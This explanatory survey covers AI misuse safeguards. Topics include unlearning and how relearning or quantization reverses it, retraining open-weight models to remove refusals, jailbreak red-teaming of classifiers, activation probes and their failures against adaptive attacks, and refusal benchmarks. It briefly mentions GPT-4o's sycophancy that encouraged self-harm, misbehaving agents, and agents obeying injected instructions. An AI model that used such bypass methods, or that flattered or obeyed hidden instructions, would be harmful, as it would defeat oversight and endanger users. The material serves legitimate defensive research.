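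*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that the unlearning methods it tested, including RMU, mostly hid knowledge rather than removing it. Earlier tests had suggested the knowledge was gone, because probes found almost nothing in the unlearned model's activations and an automated attack that quickly broke the original model failed against it. The 2024 paper used a more demanding test. For example, after a model has unlearned the years of several hundred historical events, the tester teaches it four-fifths of the years again and asks about the rest. The events are unrelated, so the relearned years don't help the model guess the others. If it gets those right, they must still have been in its weights. Across the methods tested, models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy.

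Later studies had similar results. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable, even without retraining, or to damage the model badly. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter. People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a user might accidentally undo the safeguard. The paper proposes a more durable method, but its tests used only multiple-choice questions.

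Unlearning may work better if it starts earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, a filtered model with RMU needed 0.15 million, and a filtered model with the added steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. Performance in biology, the closest neighbouring subject, fell much less than in medicine.

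The gain is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them.

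### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its outside classifiers and retrain it, so most of the safeguards described so far no longer protect it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can recall the copies either. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Users have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

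Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of ability. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. It also performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the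 tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with those models.

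The evidence supports OpenAI's decision in August 2025, but the argument behind it, which compares a new model only with the best one already available, gets less reassuring each time a developer uses it. If every developer makes only that comparison, open models can become steadily more dangerous even though each release seems to add little danger.

The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, while o4-mini had the full amount. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, so this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a developer can truthfully report filtering its data and still have a model with extensive knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues complain that model documentation often omits how much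 data the developer removed, which makes such results hard to compare. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly do this work but "are incredibly secretive" about it.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to make refusal itself harder to remove. They add a decoy signal to a finished model, so that an attacker who tries to delete the refusal feature tends to delete the decoy instead. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the standard attack fell from 85% to 1.8%, and it stayed under 10% on all six model families they tested. One run takes about two minutes on a single processor. Against an attacker who adapts to the defence, however, the success rate on Llama-3-8B rose to 65%, compared with 58% for the best of the defences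 that need more compute. The tests also excluded attackers who retrain the model, which is what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. The method is quick enough to be worth using against casual tampering, but it gives little reason to release a model that would be dangerous without its refusals.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study in which the UK AI Security Institute took part, tested filtering on models built for biologists. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and their developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the data. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much from the smallest size to the largest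 as unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss in performance was on one family of viruses, and the researchers found almost none for some others.

Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. The same team estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Such text is harder to obtain than the missing protein sequences, which are in public databases. *Deep Ignorance* argues that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require real expertise. Someone who can find and recognise thousands of the right documents is also not the novice developers worry about most. Filtering therefore probably delays a novice much more than it delays a well-funded group, although one person who did the work could share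 the retrained model with everyone else.

### Objections to filtering

Biologists have good reason to dislike filtering, since a document that would help an attacker may also help somebody design a vaccine. A narrower filter would remove less useful material, but Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering lasts when it covers a whole area of science or engineering and does poorly on niche topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer who wants the filter to work must therefore remove much harmless material along with the dangerous material.

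Removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents sacrifices less harmless knowledge. GPT-2 learned some French from occasional quotations in its English training text. A model could likewise learn dangerous facts from a few sentences in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter that removes whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content token by token from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, these models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained on data with whole documents removed. The largest was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The effect grew with model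 size, which is encouraging, though commercial models are far larger than those tested.

Another approach is to keep the knowledge where the developer can remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined a subject to a small part of a model's weights, so that a developer could delete that part for the public and keep it for trusted users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* extends this to several subjects with a method called GRAM. When the model trains on virology text, only its virology module learns, and the rest of the network stays frozen. With four such modules, one training run gives 16 possible models, because each module can be kept or deleted. A vaccine laboratory could have a model that includes virology but not nuclear physics. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the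 knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it will. For open-weight models, GRAM would help only if the developer deleted the modules before release.

These methods do little to prevent cyberattacks, because finding a security hole takes much the same skill as finding an ordinary bug. Anthropic's experiments included a cybersecurity module, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity text, but the tests did not measure whether the model became worse at breaking into computers. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and hacking seems the most likely example.

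Some researchers have worried that a model needs to know about harmful things in order to refuse them. Filtering out toxic language has sometimes made models easier to attack, which supports this worry. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that toxicity is different because it is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. A model can be rude without having read any particular document, but it can't recite a laboratory procedure that it has never seen and can't work out. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so the worry looks misplaced for technical subjects.

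Search tools are a more serious problem. A model that has never learned a fact can still look it up and explain it, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models do this well. On a hosted service, the provider can screen search results before the model uses them, as Anthropic does with its Fable models. But anyone using an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine without screening. Filtering then protects only knowledge that is hard to find or that nobody has written down clearly, including some of the practical laboratory skill that novices lack. Better models will also be able to work out more from less information. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, has written on LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, and that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not keep working as models improve. He wants developers to find ways to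 stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material even when it is in the prompt, and thinks this requires new science more than scaling up known techniques.

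## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A company that hosts its own model can screen every request and answer, including any dangerous text a user pastes in. Anthropic has published the most about how to do this. It described its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and, in January 2026, a successor that needs much less compute. Google published its own design for Gemini that same month.

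### From a written list to a score

Few real conversations about making chemical weapons are available to train a classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started instead from a written list of forbidden and allowed content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed content includes school chemistry, common medicines and the safe storage of household products. A shorter account of the same work, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed side of the list essential for limiting over-refusal. Without it, the classifier has few examples showing that most talk of chemicals is harmless.

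A language model then turns the list into training examples. The researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse write requests in every category, along with answers to them. They threw out accidental refusals, because labelling these "harmful" would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. They translated and reworded the remaining examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors. A developer that changes its policy can edit the list and generate a new training set, which is roughly how Anthropic later retuned Fable 5's biology classifier.

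The classifiers are language models too. The input classifier scores the whole request. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of the attempts it stopped the answer only after releasing some harmful information.

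Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on real multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT, for example, and by at most five points on a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The limit for single questions was 5%.

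### The prototype and the revised version

Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype and tested a revised version on automatically generated prompts. The prototype's resistance to human attackers and the revised version's low refusal rate are the headline results, but they don't describe the same system and shouldn't be combined.

Anthropic recruited a red team for the prototype, a group of people paid or invited to try to defeat a safeguard so that its developers can find and fix weaknesses. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reported jailbreaks worked on all ten questions, though nine worked on more than six. When Anthropic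 required full detail, no participant got more than six answers, even across all their attempts.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. That is too much for a working service, and refusing so many requests makes attacks much easier to withstand. The result still shows that classifiers can be very hard to get past when their developer disregards false positives.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what six good answers out of ten would be worth to somebody attempting a long procedure. They assumed that this person completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If 60% of answers are full and the rest are half-detailed, the chance of completing a step is:

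0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing ten steps in a row is then 0.77^10, or about 7%, compared with 0.95^10, or about 60%, for someone using a model without safeguards. The researchers think the 60% figure overstates what most attackers would get, because it comes from their best red-teamer, who also received feedback on which answers were good enough. But the calculation ignores that people who fail at a step can ask again. I trust the general point, that gaps in the answers matter more as a procedure gets longer, but not the exact percentages.

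The revised version used smaller and cheaper classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 conversations from claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

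These are good results, but the 0.38 points come from guarding against only one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's wider CBRN list, the false positive rate on claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Refusals also rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

People soon did better than the automated prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

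Anthropic says the contest made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone attempting a real procedure could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but the contest still showed that a low success rate on prompts written in advance is a poor guide to how long a classifier will withstand people who can adapt.

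### Judging the answer together with the request

Sometimes a request and its answer each look harmless, and the harm is clear only when they are read together. The 2025 design was weak here because its output classifier scored the answer without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took no special training. They found that the existing input classifier also worked well when it kept running as the answer was generated.

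Red-teamers tested the designs for "high-risk vulnerabilities", jailbreaks that get at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. They found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

Attacks that get past a classifier often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered 49% correctly under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A novice who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would have trouble using them, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a careful attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

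### Spending less on harmless conversations

Almost all conversations are harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every one wastes most of the money. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The cheap check can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a closer look and the user notices nothing. The expected cost is:

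cost per exchange = cost of cheap check + share escalated × cost of expensive check

Cunningham and colleagues built one cascade with a small classifier as the cheap check and another with a probe. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The probe cost almost nothing and escalated about 5.5%. If running the expensive classifier once costs 1, the formula gives these results:

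| Design | Calculation | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier on everything | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 | 0.43 |
| Probe first | about 0 + 0.055 × 1 | 0.055 |

In the cascade with the small classifier, the cheap check accounts for about 77% of the cost because it runs on every exchange. Halving the share of exchanges that are escalated would save only about 12%. To save much more, a developer has to make the cheap check nearly free.

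A cascade also weakens security, because the second classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the first one passes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier red-team tests, which works for attacks that resemble those.

### Probes and how to train them

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses the thousands of activations that the main model already computes for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

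Training a probe to screen an answer as the model writes it is awkward because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph but only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

Anthropic made two changes to deal with this. It averages the scores of the last 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm. It also gives more weight to tokens with high scores when it calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

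loss = sum over all tokens of (weight × error)

weight of a token = e^(its smoothed score) / sum of e^(smoothed score) over all tokens

The error is the standard penalty, −ln(probability the probe gave to the correct label). Suppose an exchange has only two tokens, with smoothed scores of −3 (probably harmless) and +3 (probably harmful). The weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, because the harmless start gets almost no weight. A plain average would have given 1.55, penalizing the probe for correctly scoring the start as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.04. The developer wants this heavy penalty because a single false alarm is enough to cut off a legitimate answer.

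On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the compute-intensive one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the compute-intensive classifier worked much better together than either did alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two text classifiers, which gives layered safeguards the partial independence they need.

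Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, goes further and argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but Google's results below give some reason to doubt it.

### How well the combined system worked

In the final system, a probe scores everything that Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier that needs more compute also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored the traffic without acting on it.

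| System | Compute cost, older design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with small classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of early 2025.

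Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But 0.38% was an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish it reliably from zero. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured it on real traffic, it refused 0.073%. The new system refuses about a third less than that, and the two intermediate systems refused even less than the new one. The 0.05% also covers all refused traffic, so it presumably includes some requests that should have been refused.

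Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

This is encouraging, but one high-risk jailbreak is too few for a precise comparison. If the new system were exactly as easy to beat as the older one, and finds were independent, red-teamers would find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. Red-teamers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries against the three systems that used them, less than half the older design's rate. Even this comparison is a little rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and prizes during testing.

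Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak with full detail for the cascade with the small classifier. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system might do better against the same people, but the failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours mainly shows that one is hard to find.

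### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini, which can be up to about a million tokens long. A user can submit several whole code libraries along with one sentence that asks for something harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short requests often failed on such inputs.

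When a probe averages its scores over the whole input, harmless tokens dilute the scores of harmful ones. If 20 harmful tokens each score 10 and 99,980 harmless ones score 0, the average is 0.002, far too low to flag the input. In Google's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. A more flexible probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%.

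Google's chosen probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In the example above, the highest is 10, however long the rest of the input is. This probe missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Relying on the highest score can easily lead a probe to flag harmless inputs, because a longer input contains more passages that might score high by chance. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

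Kramár and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on long inputs. It performed about as well as their best designs but cost 22 times as much to train. They trained their own probe only on short inputs, so Google can retrain it cheaply when attacks change.

The table compares Google's chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Google instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
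|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Using a tiny fraction of the computation, the probe did about as well as the language model on simple attacks, but it missed about twice as many gradual and disguised ones. If a model's activations were much harder to manipulate than its output, the probe should have done relatively well on disguised attacks. The result is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, but it doesn't settle the question, because Google's probe used one layer of the model and Anthropic's used all of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't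 do much against attackers who adapt.

Google combines the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a two-threshold cascade. It allows requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends those in between to Gemini. When the probe sent about 8% of requests to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's cascade always runs the expensive classifier before blocking anything, which is slower but can clear a legitimate user whom the first classifier flagged by mistake.

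When Google set the thresholds, it counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. This is reasonable for a product with a huge number of ordinary users, but it means that security professionals get more false alarms, and the overall error rate doesn't show this.

### Why most flags are wrong

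Because harmful exchanges are so rare, most flags are wrong even at a false positive rate a hundred times lower than the 5% in the earlier example. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

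95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, still only 2% of its flags would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 105,000. The number of harmful exchanges is invented, and no provider knows the true number, but the result is similar for any number that is small compared with the total.

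Whether these false alarms matter depends on what the service does after a flag. If it withholds only the flagged answer, it wrongly blocks about one exchange in 2,000, which most users would never notice. If it closes the account or calls the police, about 98% of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. A flag is therefore reliable enough to justify withholding an answer, but far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

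A slower second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms and confirm 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 50 false alarms and 86 true ones, so a confirmed flag is right 63% of the time. This assumes that whatever misled the classifier doesn't also mislead the reviewers, which is optimistic if both work from the same written policy.

False alarms also fall repeatedly on the same people. An average of one in 2,000 could mean that a toxicologist gets blocked every week while a novelist never does. A provider can't treat several flags on one account as independent evidence of guilt, because the user may just be a chemist whose ordinary questions keep triggering the classifier.

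### Why cybersecurity is harder

Cybersecurity requests are harder to screen than CBRN requests because attackers' and defenders' requests overlap. Google's probe wrongly flagged ordinary coding requests 0.7% of the time and harmless security questions almost ten times as often.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as running commands and reading the results. Suppose a user tells one to list the computers on a network, check which software each one runs, log in with a password from a file and copy some records. Any of these might be an ordinary request from a system administrator. Together they could be a routine backup or data theft, depending mostly on who owns the network.

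A service that checks every step also gets more chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for a harmless task with *n* independent checks, each with a false positive rate of *p*:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Even at a 0.05% rate, a session with 1,000 checks would have a 39% chance. These figures assume that checks are independent. Checks on neighbouring steps aren't, so the true chances are probably lower. Developers should still measure false alarms per task, because a product with a very low rate per message can interrupt many of its users' long jobs.

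Gao also found that a probe can be good at ranking but useless as an alarm. One probe was designed to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. It scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao says the test had too few unsafe cases to support a firm conclusion. The result is still a good reason to ask developers who report only a ranking score for the detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

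Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is 5% or less, and about 6,000 for a rate of 0.05% or less. A large provider can easily collect that many, but a company that builds a specialised agent for a few customers may not be able to. Steps from the same long task don't count as independent examples.

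The developer Reflection AI has made the most detailed attempt to build a probe for agents. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI train their probes on labels for whole turns of a conversation, and Google uses labels for whole conversations. Reflection AI divided its agents' sessions into over a million smaller chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label most of them as harmful or harmless. Its probe also carries a summary forward from token to token, so its score for a command depends partly on what came before.

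With a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model acting as a classifier. The probe also flagged a simulated session that the language model missed, in which a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine cleanup after a contract ended. The language models did better than the probe on single requests outside any longer task, at least when the threshold allowed few false positives, so the probe's advantage seems to be specific to long sessions.

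At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some about a million tokens long, which is a tolerable rate for ordinary programmers. The 5% figure came from a much harder set that included a lot of legitimate security work.

The probe did less well on timing. Of 2,828 harmful test sessions, it raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865, raised it later in 795, and never raised one in 168. So in about a third of harmful sessions, the agent completed at least one harmful chunk without an alarm. This doesn't always cause serious harm, because some chunks are only requests or explanations. But an agent acts on real computers, and stopping it after it has deleted records is much less useful than cutting off a chatbot partway through an answer.

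Alfano and colleagues also found that probes trained on labels for chunks were much better at finding the harmful part of a session, while probes trained on labels for whole sessions were slightly better at telling whether a session contained any harm. A provider that wants to stop a single command needs to find the harmful part, while one that reviews accounts afterwards may care more about identifying harmful sessions.

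OpenAI reached a similar view in 2026 while dealing with misbehaviour by its own long-running agents. It wrote that a safeguard should check what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. Safeguards against cyberattacks clearly need the same check, but a classifier can base it only on the session it is scoring. If the user spreads the work over several sessions, the provider has to connect them in its logs. If the whole session looks exactly like an authorised security test, the provider needs to know whether the network's owner agreed to it, which no classifier can determine from the text.

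## Test sets that measure refusal and over-refusal

Each developer tests its safeguards in its own way, which makes the results hard to compare. A public test set avoids this problem because it is a fixed list of requests, with rules for marking the replies, that anyone can run on any model they have access to. The meaning of the scores depends on who wrote the requests and how well the marking works.

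### How an automated test runs

Suppose one prompt asks for a plan to sabotage a data centre, and the test's designers have decided that the model should withhold it. A script sends the prompt, saves the reply and passes both to a grader, which is usually another language model with written instructions. The grader labels the reply, and the script averages the labels over all the prompts to get a score. Nobody has to read the replies, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model.

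The label can record whether the model refused, whether the answer was harmful, or whether the answer would have been useful. One often can't be inferred from the others. A model might apologise and then supply the plan anyway, which only looks like a refusal. It might agree to help but invent a plan that could never work. Or it might withhold the plan but explain how data centres protect themselves, which is harmless and would satisfy most people who are curious about the subject.

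Early graders mostly looked for signs of refusal. Some searched replies for words such as "sorry" and so missed models that apologised before complying (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *FORTRESS*). Two test sets from 2024 improved on this. HarmBench used a model trained to judge whether a reply carried out the harmful request, and StrongREJECT scored how specific and convincing the reply was, because many apparent jailbreaks produced vague or useless text. Neither covers weapons science in depth, which is one reason researchers have built new test sets.

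### Who writes the prompts, and what they cover

FORTRESS comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations. Its red-teamers tried attacks on several companies' models in the spring of 2025, then wrote 500 public prompts, each a single message. For each prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it gives instructions for a particular kind of attack. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used.

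Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) relied much more on automation to build *SoSBench*. They collected hazardous substances and concepts from official regulations, looked up technical synonyms, and had a language model write requests that used them. They discarded requests that drew no harmful answer from any of three small models with weak safeguards. The set has 3,000 prompts, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. It is a good test of whether a model recognises a hazard under its technical name.

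AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the largest of these sets. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts from three suppliers. Half are for practice, and the other half are secret and determine the official grade. The prompts imitate people who ask for something harmful directly and people who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers. They should therefore be easier for a model to handle safely than the prompts in FORTRESS.

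Japan's AnswerCarefully is the smallest of these test sets. *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (Sekine, 2025), a presentation on Japanese safety benchmarks, describes 1,800 handwritten questions with reference answers, of which 336 are for evaluation. They include problems that a translated American test would miss, such as telephone fraud in which the caller poses as a relative. The set covers all kinds of chatbot risks, so only a small part of it can concern weapons or attacks.

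| Test set | Harmful or sensitive prompts | Authors of the prompts | Grader | Harmless prompts for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 500 public, more than 1,010 in all | Expert red-teamers | Three language models | One for each harmful prompt |
| SoSBench | 3,000 | A language model, working from regulations and templates | GPT-5 | None |
| AILuminate | 24,000, half of them secret | Three suppliers | A secret group of models | None |
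| AnswerCarefully | 336 for evaluation | People, by hand | People, in a comparison of 12 systems | Planned |

Terrorism gets little space in any of these test sets. FORTRESS has 87 prompts on it, compared with 180 on CBRN weapons and explosives. AILuminate gives those weapons a separate category and grade, but it lists terrorism under violent crimes, together with murder, kidnapping and cruelty to animals, so a good grade for violent crimes could hide poor results on terrorism. SoSBench has no terrorism category. A Korean extension of FORTRESS has the most extensive coverage, with 183 of its 1,235 tasks on terrorist financing, recruitment or attack planning.

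Another limitation of FORTRESS and AILuminate is that each test is a single message, so they can't cover cases like the railway station example, where the threat came in earlier messages.

General refusal sets neglect cyberattacks too. Knight and colleagues left offensive hacking out of FORTRESS because they couldn't set an objective threshold for harm or separate attack from defence. AILuminate groups hacking with fraud and theft under nonviolent crimes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is inadequate when the same help serves attackers and defenders, and notes that designing better policies has received little attention. Cybersecurity does have specialised tests, including those OpenAI and Anthropic report for their own models, but terrorism has far fewer.

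### How models score

The FORTRESS risk score is the percentage of a prompt's questions that the judges answer with "yes", averaged over all prompts. If the judges answer "yes" to three of six questions, the response scores 50. An average of 14 could mean that 14% of responses were as harmful as possible and the rest harmless, or that most responses contained a little harmful detail.

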